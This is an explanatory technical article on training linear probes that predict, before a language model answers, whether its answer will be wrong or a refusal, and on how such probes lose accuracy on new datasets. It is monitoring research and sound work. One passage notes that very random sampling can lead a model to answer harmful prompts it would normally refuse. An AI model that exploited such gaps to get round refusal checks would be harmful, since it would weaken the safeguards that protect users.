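# How to train probes that predict a language model's behavior before it answers and still work on new domains

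## What is a pre-generation behavior probe, and how is one trained?

A pre-generation probe is a small classifier that predicts how a language model will respond to a prompt before the model starts writing. Its input is a list of numbers that the model computes while processing the prompt. Its output is a score that estimates, for example, how likely the answer is to be wrong. Training changes the classifier but not the language model.

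Pre-generation probes are useful mainly because they give an estimate before the model answers. If the answer will probably be wrong, an operator can fetch relevant documents first or send the question to a person instead of paying for that answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to choose which of several models should handle each question. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Probes can also help preserve refusals. Very random sampling can make a model answer harmful prompts that it would otherwise refuse, and in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to help catch those prompts before the model answers. The check added at most 0.5% to the median response time for prompts that the model does not refuse.

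All of this depends on the probe working on questions unlike those it was trained on. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani et al., 2026) describes a typical case in which someone trains an error monitor on existing question logs and then deploys it on a new hospital's portal. Probes often lose accuracy when moved like this, and much recent research is about preventing that loss.

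### Hidden states and the last prompt token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. Each token in this model has 29 vectors, one from each layer and one that enters the first layer.

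In models of this kind, a token's hidden state can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so only the last token of the prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its answer from this position, so the vector there is the last one available before the answer begins. Most pre-generation probes use this vector, called the prompt-final hidden state, at one chosen layer. Jafar and colleagues used layer 17 of Google's Gemma-3-4B, where the vector has 2,560 numbers.

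Chat software wraps the user's words in a template, so the last token of the prompt is often one of a few fixed tokens that follow the question and mark the start of the model's turn. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried several of these closing positions and tuned the choice along with the layer. Other designs combine the hidden states of all the prompt tokens. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) uses a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.

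### The training procedure

For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) aimed to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve a programming task on its first attempt. It used 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

1. Run the model over each prompt without letting it write, and store the prompt-final hidden state. This gave one vector of 2,560 numbers per task at each of eight upper layers.
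2. Let the model write its answer.
3. Grade the answer. Here the task's unit tests decided: 178 first attempts passed and 266 failed.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts pass or fail from the stored vector, using 80% of the tasks.
5. Score the classifier on the remaining 20%.

Before fitting, Di Cicco rescaled each of the 2,560 coordinates to have mean 0 and variance 1, then applied principal component analysis, which replaces the coordinates with a smaller set of directions along which the data vary most. The whole procedure ran 50 times with different random splits. Cross-validation within the training portion determined the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Picking the layer with the best test score would have let the test tasks influence training and made the result look better than it was.

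The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so some of the probe's success could have come from length. Di Cicco subtracted from every coordinate the part that length predicts linearly and refitted the probe. It still reached 0.842, which rules out length as the main explanation. But the test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so these scores don't show whether the probe works on new kinds of questions.

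Running the language model takes most of the computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted their probe to 10,000 stored vectors in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Training on 160 questions gave robust performance, and training on 2,560 gave the same performance as the full set of 48,540 trivia questions.

### Two standard probes

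The simpler of the two common classifiers is the difference-of-means probe, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. Average the hidden states of the questions that the model answered correctly, average those of the questions that it got wrong, and subtract:

w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

The score of a new hidden state h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

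score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ = ½ (μ_correct + μ_incorrect)

If hidden states had just two numbers, with a correct average of (3, 1) and an incorrect average of (1, 1), then w would be (2, 0) and the midpoint would be (2, 1). A new hidden state (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, slightly on the correct side. Its second coordinate wouldn't affect the score, because both averages have the same second coordinate.

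Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict the labels. It turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a label y of 1 for the outcome of interest and 0 otherwise, training chooses w and b to minimize

½ ‖w‖² − C · Σ ( y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) )

where the sum runs over the training questions. The sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy loss, which grows when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. The first term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. C sets how much the fit to the data counts against the penalty, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Some penalty is close to unavoidable. With a few hundred vectors of 2,560 numbers each, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training questions perfectly, even if someone has shuffled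 the labels at random. Jafar and colleagues chose C from four values between 0.01 and 10, while Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, kept it at 1.0 for their linear probe.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give quite different directions from the same data, because only logistic regression accounts for how coordinates vary together. When Kazei used both to separate refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, the two directions were 63 degrees apart.

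### Correctness, hallucination and refusal

The classifier learns whatever the labels contain, so the grading step decides what the probe predicts. Three targets are common.

**Correctness** means agreeing with a reference answer or passing a test. Code can be checked with unit tests. Jafar and colleagues counted a short factual answer as an error if it did not match a reference exactly and its word overlap with the reference (token F1) was below 0.50. Their medical answers were too long for this method, so they used a second language model to compare each one with the reference.

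**Hallucination** means a fluent answer that is false or has no support. In practice, the label often marks only whether an answer is incorrect. Mrykhin and Malykh labeled a trivia answer hallucinated if it did not contain the reference string. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and used a judge model to check for invented details, such as objects that are not in the picture.

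**Refusal** means that the model declines to answer, either because the request looks harmful or because it lacks the knowledge. Some responses fall between refusing and answering. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) grades responses on four levels from full refusal to full compliance, then merges them into two. Searching for stock apologies is an easy way to label refusals, but trained classifiers are more accurate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the safety classifier WildGuard's labels matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses to a refusal test set, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5% over all responses, including partly helpful ones that annotators disagreed on.

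These targets overlap. Kazei sorted 784 answers from Qwen3-1.7B into 235 correct answers, 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. A grader that only marks answers correct or incorrect would count the refusals as errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as incorrect, and those answers fell at the extreme low end of their correctness score. A correctness probe may therefore work partly by predicting when the model will decline to answer.

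The training label also depends on which answer is graded. Many studies grade the single answer produced by greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token. Under random sampling, the same model may answer the same question correctly six times in ten. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers per question and used the share that were wrong as the training label. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, this raised the AUROC of the same type of probe on Gemma-4-E2B from 0.732 with single greedy labels to 0.780.

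### Probes that read a finished answer

The idea of predicting success from the question alone goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an added output at the last question token to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. On held-out trivia questions, their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so their predictor was not a probe in the sense used here. The paper also tests P(True), where the model is shown a question and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is right.

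The same distinction applies to probes. An answer-conditioned probe uses a hidden state taken once the context contains an answer, whether the model wrote the answer or the experimenter supplied it. Several papers test both kinds of probe. Mrykhin and Malykh call the two positions "to-be-generated" and "second-last-token", and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses nearly the same names.

An answer-conditioned probe predicts whether a particular answer is right, while a pre-generation probe predicts whether the model will get the question right. Knowing how difficult the question is helps a lot with the second task, but it may not help with the first. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, gives its answer-conditioned probe every question exactly twice, once with a correct answer appended and once with an incorrect one, so hard and easy questions have the same share of correct answers. Even if such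 a probe works very well, that doesn't show whether anything in the prompt-final hidden state predicts errors.

Direct comparisons also show no fixed difference between probing before and after the answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that a linear probe for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD scored 0.797 after the answer and 0.640 before it. They expect the gap to widen as answers get longer, because more of the uncertainty then arises during generation. Yet on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their attention probe for Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better before the answer (0.790) than after (0.766). *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the AUROC for Pythia-1.4B fell from 0.663 before any output to 0.580 four positions later. If a training method helps an answer-conditioned probe on new datasets, that is only indirect evidence that it would help a pre-generation probe, so the method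 still has to be tested on pre-generation probes directly.

### AUROC and average precision

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose that the positive cases are wrong answers and that a probe has scored five questions for risk of error:

| Question | Probe score | Model's answer |
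|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | right |
| D | 0.4 | wrong |
| E | 0.2 | right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. A scores above B, C and E, so three pairs are in the right order. D scores above E but below B and C, which adds a fourth. The AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

To compute average precision, we go down the same ranking from the top and, at each wrong answer, record the share of wrong answers among the questions so far. We then average those shares. At A the share is 1 out of 1, and at D it is 2 out of 4, so the average precision is 0.75. If the two wrong answers had come second and third instead, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but average precision would drop to 0.58, because the riskiest-looking question would be a false alarm. That difference matters to someone who can review only the top few questions.

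Chance level for AUROC is always 0.5, but for average precision it is roughly the share of positive cases, here 0.40. The model got 8 of 130 test questions wrong on one of Jafar and colleagues' medical datasets and 93 of 130 wrong on another. An average precision of 0.40 would be more than six times chance on the first dataset and well below chance on the second.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would change neither. A probe can therefore rank well but be poorly calibrated, with probabilities that are far off. Small counts are a more immediate problem. If a test set has only 8 errors, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.125, which is more than many of the gains that papers report for better training methods.

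## How much accuracy do probes lose on datasets they were not trained on?

Probes lose anywhere from almost none to all of their predictive value, depending mostly on how much the new questions differ from the training questions. Probes trained on trivia rank questions about cities at least as well as they rank trivia, but probes trained on medical questions do no better than guessing on reading comprehension. The choice of language model also seems to matter, though fewer experiments address this.

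### Measuring transfer

The source is the dataset a probe is trained on, and the target is the different dataset it is tested or used on. The most direct test of transfer is to train one probe on each dataset and test every probe on every dataset, which produces a transfer matrix. With nine datasets, the matrix has nine scores for probes on their own datasets and 72 for probes on other datasets. Each direction has its own score, so training on exam questions and testing on patient forums is separate from the reverse.

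A leave-one-dataset-out test instead trains on eight of the nine datasets and tests on the ninth, repeating this until every dataset has been the test set once. This is closer to what a developer with several datasets would do. But its scores combine the accuracy lost by moving to a new dataset with any accuracy gained by training on several datasets, so one-source tests isolate the loss better.

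A low score on the target can mean that the probe failed to transfer, or that errors on the target are hard for any probe to predict. The target-trained reference, a probe trained on labeled data from the target itself, helps to tell these apart. Jafar and colleagues use three scores, following a 2024 paper by Calderon and colleagues on domain shift:

- SS is the source probe's AUROC on test questions from the source.
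- ST is the same probe's AUROC on test questions from the target.
- TT is the target-trained reference's AUROC on those target questions.

Two differences follow:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Suppose a probe trained on trivia scores 0.80 on trivia and 0.65 on exam questions, while a probe trained on exam questions scores 0.67 on exam questions. The source drop is 0.15 but the target drop is only 0.02, so nearly all of the fall comes from exam questions being harder to predict. The two drops can differ a lot for a single pair of datasets, but their averages over a complete matrix are equal because every dataset serves as source and as target equally often.

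A probe trained on other datasets can beat the target-trained reference, which can be poor if the target's training data contain few errors. MedRedQA, a set of medical questions from Reddit, is an extreme case. The model got only 8 of 130 test questions wrong, and the probe that Jafar and colleagues trained and tested there scored 0.419, which is below chance.

A fair test also has to tune the probe on source data only, because otherwise the result doesn't show how the probe would do on a dataset that nobody has labeled. Jafar and colleagues chose the penalty strength by cross-validation within the source's training questions and rescaled the hidden states with the source's means and variances. For reading comprehension, they kept all questions about the same passage in the same fold. The layer must also be chosen on source data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked each model's layer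 on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. At that layer, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.499 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Picking the layer with the best GSM8K score would have raised this to 0.625.

Duplicate questions can also leak target data into training, since many public datasets draw on the same websites and exams. Jafar and colleagues compared all 36 pairs of their medical datasets. They found one exact match, between two datasets that both draw on Reddit's AskDocs forum. By comparing short character sequences, they also found 29 pairs of near-duplicate questions between OpenMedQA and MedQA-open, which share exam material. In some of these pairs, one question was in one dataset's training split and its near-duplicate was in the other dataset's test split.

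They dropped the exact duplicate from the one-source tests. For the leave-one-dataset-out tests, they also tried holding out both related datasets. The mean AUROC on the four affected datasets was 0.577 with one held out and 0.587 with both, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. The five reading-comprehension datasets had no questions in common.

### Medical questions and reading comprehension

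The study by Jafar and colleagues is the most controlled test of pre-generation probes across datasets. It uses one model, Gemma-3-4B, which answers by greedy decoding. The probe is a logistic regression that gives extra weight to the rarer outcome, and its input is always the output of layer 17 at the last prompt token.

The first group of data has 650 questions from each of nine English medical datasets:

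- MedQuAD draws on health pages from the US National Institutes of Health.
- MedicationQA has consumers' questions about drugs.
- MedRedQA and AskD-English come from the AskDocs forum.
- AfriMed-QA has short-answer clinical questions from Africa.
- OpenMedQA and MedQA-open have exam questions.
- HealthCareMagic and iCliniq come from online consultations.

The second group has 647 questions from each of five reading-comprehension datasets: SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SearchQA. Each prompt includes a passage, and the model has to give a short answer from it. In both groups, roughly half of each dataset went to training, 98 questions to validation, about 130 to testing, and about 97 to experiments on adapting to a new dataset.

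All the medical questions share one prompt template, and all the reading-comprehension questions share another. Testing a probe on a different dataset from the same group therefore changes the questions but keeps the instructions the same. The share of wrong answers still ranges from 6.2% to 71.5% across the medical datasets and from 8.5% to 55.4% across the reading-comprehension datasets.

| AUROC in Jafar and colleagues' tests | Trained on medical questions | Trained on reading comprehension |
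|---|---|---|
| Own dataset | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| Another dataset in the same group | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| Lowest and highest pair in the group | 0.378 and 0.808 | 0.526 and 0.834 |
| Pairs in which the target-trained reference won | 49 of 72 | 15 of 20 |
| The other group | 0.500 | 0.489 |

The average drops within a group were similar, 0.066 for medicine and 0.051 for reading comprehension, but the medical probes started much closer to the chance level of 0.5. They lost more than half of their advantage over chance (from 0.124 to 0.058), while the reading-comprehension probes lost about a fifth of theirs (from 0.259 to 0.209).

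Scores also vary widely around these averages, so a single deployed probe may do much better or worse than the average suggests. A probe trained on MedQuAD scored 0.808 on AfriMed-QA. One trained on OpenMedQA scored 0.378 on HealthCareMagic, which means it tended to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. In reading comprehension, the score was 0.834 from TriviaQA to SearchQA and 0.526 from SQuAD to HotpotQA. Some of the medical spread is probably noise, because HealthCareMagic has only 19 errors in its test set and three other medical datasets have between 8 and 10. These small counts also make it hard to interpret the 23 medical pairs in which the transferred probe did at least as well as the reference probe trained on the target dataset. A few may be good transfers, and others may only show that the reference was weak.

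Probes did not transfer usefully between medical questions and reading comprehension. Those trained on medical questions averaged 0.500 on reading comprehension (95% interval 0.443 to 0.560), and those trained on reading comprehension averaged 0.489 on medical questions (0.440 to 0.537). Scores on individual target datasets ranged from 0.356 to 0.739, but the highest was on iCliniq, which has only 8 errors.

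This was a large shift. The medical questions ask the model to recall facts and write an answer of up to about 100 words, while the reading-comprehension questions ask it to find a few words in a passage. The topics, instructions and grading methods also differ. Jafar and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of these changes, and their experiment can't show which one contributed most.

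### From trivia to cities, medals and math

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got much better results with a different kind of shift. They trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on five other datasets without retraining. Three of these ask for facts in a narrow area: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic gold medal. The fourth is simple arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth is GSM8K. Every question is open-ended, so the model can't get many right by guessing.

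They compared the probes with two methods that don't use hidden states. One is a classifier trained on TriviaQA to predict the model's success from an embedding of the question (a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text). The other is to ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100%. The last three rows of the table are averages over the six models.

| AUROC | TriviaQA | Cities | Arithmetic | Notable people | Medals | GSM8K |
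|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
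| Probe, mean | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.665 | 0.557 |
| Text-embedding classifier, mean | 0.807 | 0.683 | 0.444 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.575 |
| Stated confidence, mean | 0.572 | 0.631 | 0.612 | 0.577 | 0.553 | 0.543 |

Probes trained on trivia scored higher on average on questions about cities than on trivia, so the source drop is negative here. The reason is that it is easier to predict which questions about cities a model will get wrong than which trivia questions, not that transfer improved the probes. Their scores on notable people were close to their trivia scores, and their scores on medals were clearly worse for every model.

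The text-embedding classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA itself for five of the six models, but it fell well behind on cities, people and medals, and averaged 0.444 on arithmetic. So the wording of a question predicts errors well within one dataset, but much of what a text classifier learns there doesn't carry over to others. The hidden state seems to contain information about the model's own ability that carries over better.

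Outside TriviaQA and GSM8K, the probe had the best score in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. One exception was the medals dataset for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the text classifier scored 0.622 and the probe scored 0.586. The other was arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B, where the model's stated confidence was highly predictive, with an AUROC of 0.913.

Transfer clearly failed on GSM8K, where scores ranged from 0.499 to 0.601. The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on average, but neither worked well. Training on more trivia data didn't help, since scores stayed near chance at every training size.

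Probes trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, so the hidden states contain some information about whether the model will answer them correctly. Probes trained on TriviaQA classified only 50% of the GSM8K questions correctly. A badly placed cutoff between "will be right" and "will be wrong" could explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because the TriviaQA probes also ranked the questions poorly as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

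A probe trained on trivia averaged 0.834 on plain sums (the arithmetic column), which suggests that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' conclusion that the correctness signal doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning is too broad. The difficulty may lie in multi-step word problems, where a model can go wrong at any step.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on each dataset in turn. TriviaQA gave the best transfer overall, which they attribute to its variety of topics. Probes from the smaller datasets sometimes transferred well (cities and notable people, for example) and sometimes didn't. A probe trained on one narrow dataset will therefore probably lose more accuracy than the table suggests.

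### Larger changes of task

Other evidence, all of it indirect, also suggests that the task matters most. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, built transfer matrices for five models across six kinds of task: trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgment and finding vulnerable code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong sentiment label.

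Their classifiers don't read one layer's hidden state. They read individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks of all layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. The feature for neuron j is

feature_j = a_j · ‖w_j‖

where a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is the vector through which the neuron adds to the hidden state. This gives hundreds of thousands of features per model. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets most weights to exactly zero and leaves a small set of "hallucination neurons". The features came out identical whenever two different prompts led the model to the same answer tokens, so they probably reflect the answer and not just the prompt. That is why the study is only indirect evidence about pre-generation probes.

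The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on other tasks. Guessing scores 0.5, so they kept about a fifth of their advantage over guessing. AUROC fell clearly for all five models, by 0.160 to 0.294. Code was the most isolated task, but the code classifiers reached only 0.585 on code, so they had little to transfer.

The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both involve structured reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is their shared answer format, since they are the only two of the six datasets where the model picks from four or five written answers. Some transfers scored far below chance, such as 0.210 from code to moral judgment on Nemotron-Mini-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that the same neurons predict errors in one task and correct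 answers in another, but that test had only 66 questions, and the smallest test set in the study had 26.

Jafar and colleagues describe two other studies with consistent results. Evan Duan's *Do Correctness Probes Transfer?* (2026) tested probes across seven datasets in three model families and found that they transfer better within a family of tasks than between task families. Those probes read a marker that the model writes just before its answer, slightly later than pre-generation probes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) varied one thing at a time in medical questions, with a candidate answer already in the prompt. Moving to a different dataset reduced probe performance more than changing the medical specialty or rewriting the text in another register. If that also holds for probes used before the model answers, a change of topic or register alone is a fairly mild shift.

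### Differences between models

The same change of dataset can barely affect one model's probe and make another's useless. Kazei trained correctness probes on each of three factual datasets, using the last prompt token, and tested each probe on the other two datasets without refitting. The datasets were TriviaQA, PopQA (questions built from a database of facts) and Kazei's own ConfabQA, which includes obscure facts and events after the models' training cutoff.

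The score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label in the target dataset. The table shows it in percentage points, averaged over the three own-dataset tests and the six transfers.

| Model | Own dataset | Other datasets | Share kept | Transfers that beat the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |
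| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Llama's probe transferred well. When trained on TriviaQA or PopQA, it was about 94% accurate on ConfabQA, slightly better than the probe trained on ConfabQA itself (93.5%). Qwen's probe was weak even on the datasets it was trained on. Gemma's probe did much better on its own datasets than always guessing the more common label, and four of its six transfers beat that guess by an average of 8.3 points. Its average margin across all six was negative because of the other two transfers, both to PopQA. Accuracy there was 38.3% and 46.8%, while always guessing "wrong" would have been right about 80% of the time.

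Those two very poor results may overstate how much of the probe's ranking ability was lost on Gemma, because Kazei's transfer scores are accuracies. Accuracy can fall because the cutoff is misplaced, even if the probe still ranks examples well. For the same reason, the 81% retained on Llama isn't comparable with the AUROC results of Jafar and colleagues.

Llama's probe may transfer well partly because it predicts refusals. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen, and a refusal counts as not correct. When Kazei removed the refusals and tested within single datasets, the Llama probe kept about 83% of its advantage over classifiers that see only the question text. Refusals therefore probably don't explain most of the signal, but the check didn't cover transfer between datasets. Kazei suspects that the models differ because Llama's post-training taught it to decline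 questions it tends to get wrong.

This evidence does not support ranking model families. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well across more pairs of datasets than probes on any other model, which fits Kazei's result. But the 70B model's trivia-trained probe had the second-lowest score of the six on notable people, and Llama 3.1 8B's had the lowest on cities.

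*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tested a different kind of transfer on three models, including two that Kazei tested, and the one that did well for Kazei did badly. The paper trained probes on TriviaQA at an added true/false token and then applied them to text without that token. The signal clearly carried over on Gemma 2 2B, was near chance on Llama 3.2 3B and was not significant on Qwen 2.5 3B. This evidence is indirect, because the probes learned from a token that prompts for a true/false verdict, and a new token position is not the same as a new dataset.

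## Why does a probe that works on one dataset fail on another?

On a new dataset, the model's hidden states often still contain information about errors, but along a different direction from the one the probe learned. The probe may also rely on surface cues such as prompt length, or on how hard a question is for models in general, and these can stop predicting errors when the questions change. The new dataset may also have a different error rate or count different answers as errors. The fix depends on the cause, since a wrong direction calls for different training data, while a misplaced cutoff for predicting an error may need only a small adjustment.

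### The useful direction changes

A linear probe scores a hidden state by its position along one direction, so two probes can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared probes trained separately on six datasets. Every probe worked reasonably well on its own dataset, but the directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular. The main exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which resembled each other and were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. The researchers suspect that some of the other directions capture cues that correlate with correct answers in only one dataset.

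*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, though the evidence is indirect because the models were given answers along with the questions. The researchers trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their main training set was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three other datasets (science questions, commonsense questions and claims to fact-check), the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, where each item combines a question, a passage and an answer, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, but a probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval probe directions were about 85 degrees apart, with an absolute cosine of 0.08.

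So HaluEval's hidden states separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, and the TruthfulQA probes still did worse than guessing. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in dataset A, right answers cluster around (2, 0) and wrong answers around (−2, 0). A probe trained there uses only the first coordinate, and a higher score means "probably right". Dataset B has four questions:

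| Question in dataset B | Hidden state | Score from A's probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 10) | −1 | right |
| 2 | (1, 12) | 1 | right |
| 3 | (0, −10) | 0 | wrong |
| 4 | (2, −12) | 2 | wrong |

A's probe ranks the right answer above the wrong one in only one of the four right-wrong pairs (question 2 above question 3), so its AUROC is 0.25. A probe refitted on B would use the second coordinate and have an AUROC of 1.0. The average right answer in B is (0, 11) and the average wrong answer is (1, −11), so the difference-of-means direction is (−1, 22), which has a cosine of −0.05 with A's direction.

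The directions are nearly perpendicular, but the score is far below chance because AUROC and the cosine measure different things. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same standard deviation s, and their averages differ by d. Then

AUROC = Φ( d / (s√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 0, the AUROC is 0.5. If d is even slightly negative and s is small, the AUROC can be very low. The cosine instead compares d with the whole distance between the two averages, most of which may lie in directions that the probe ignores. Exactly perpendicular directions could therefore explain a score near 0.5 on HaluEval, but a score of 0.18 also requires incorrect answers to lie further along the probe's "correct" direction than correct ones do.

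The cosine is the same in both directions, so it also can't explain why transfer sometimes works in only one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) provides an example, though again an indirect one, because its probes predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on TriviaQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on MNLI.

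Jafar and colleagues provide more direct evidence about pre-generation probes. They took the 250 hidden-state coordinates that best separated wrong from right answers in the combined data. In each training dataset, they checked whether each coordinate's average was higher for wrong answers or for right ones. This difference had the same sign in all four reading comprehension training datasets for 82.6% of the coordinates, but in all eight medical training datasets for only 23.1%.

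Agreement across eight datasets is a stricter test than agreement across four, because if the signs were random, 12.5% of coordinates would agree across four datasets and only 0.8% across eight. The medical coordinates therefore agreed far more often than chance, but most still reversed sign in at least one dataset. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since several medical datasets contain few errors. When a selection rule favored coordinates with equally strong separation in every dataset, regardless of sign, an even smaller share of the medical coordinates it chose kept one sign (10.7%).

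The signal that transfers may also lie in directions along which the training data vary little. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tested this on Gemma 2 2B by retraining the probe on only the directions, out of 2,304, along which the TriviaQA hidden states varied most. Transfer to PopQA held up with 256 directions, disappeared with 16 or fewer and fell below chance with 4. Performance on TriviaQA fell much less. This evidence is indirect because the probes read an added true/false token, but it suggests that a probe can do well on its training dataset using only the directions that vary most there and still fail on another dataset.

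When the direction is the problem, a natural fix is to train on several datasets at once. This greatly improved transfer for most of the models that Cho and colleagues tested.

### Prompt length, wording and topic

Suppose the longest prompts in the training data are also the hardest. A probe can then predict errors partly from length. If long prompts in the new dataset are easy because they include helpful context, the same probe will rank those prompts wrongly.

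One way to check for this is residualization, the subtraction that Di Cicco used in the study of code correctness. For each coordinate j of the hidden state, he fitted a straight line on the training tasks:

predicted h_j = a_j + b_j · n

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. He then replaced each coordinate by its residual:

residual_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j · n)

For example, if the line fitted to a coordinate is 1.0 + 0.002n, where n is the prompt's length in tokens, the predicted value for a 500-token prompt is 2.0. Subtracting that from an actual value of 2.3 leaves 0.3. Di Cicco applied the same subtraction to the test tasks, using the lines fitted on the training tasks, and refitted all the lines for each of the 50 random splits.

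After this step, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. Because the method removes only linear effects, Di Cicco also tried a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network on length alone. They scored between 0.642 and 0.657, no better than logistic regression, so a nonlinear relationship between length and failure is unlikely to explain much of what remained. Other cues, such as the topic of the task, are still in the residuals. Removing the effect of length may also remove useful information, because long tasks may be harder for the model.

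A broader check is to see how well the text alone predicts the labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor. It comes from classifiers that see only simple features of the input, such as which short sequences of letters or words it contains. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. Garg then computes how much of the space between them a probe covers:

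share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. The results are indirect evidence here because those probes judge whether a complete statement is true, rather than predicting behavior before the model answers. On two datasets that compare the sizes of numbers, the floor was between 0.97 and 0.99 accuracy, so a high probe score there is almost no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the wording. When Garg trained the text classifiers on the same two datasets and tested them on statements about Spanish–English translation, the floor dropped to 0.49. The published probes reached 0.97 on that transfer. With the ceiling set at 1, they covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the headroom.

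The fair baseline for a transferred probe is therefore a text classifier trained on the same source dataset and tested on the same target dataset, such as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text-embedding classifier.

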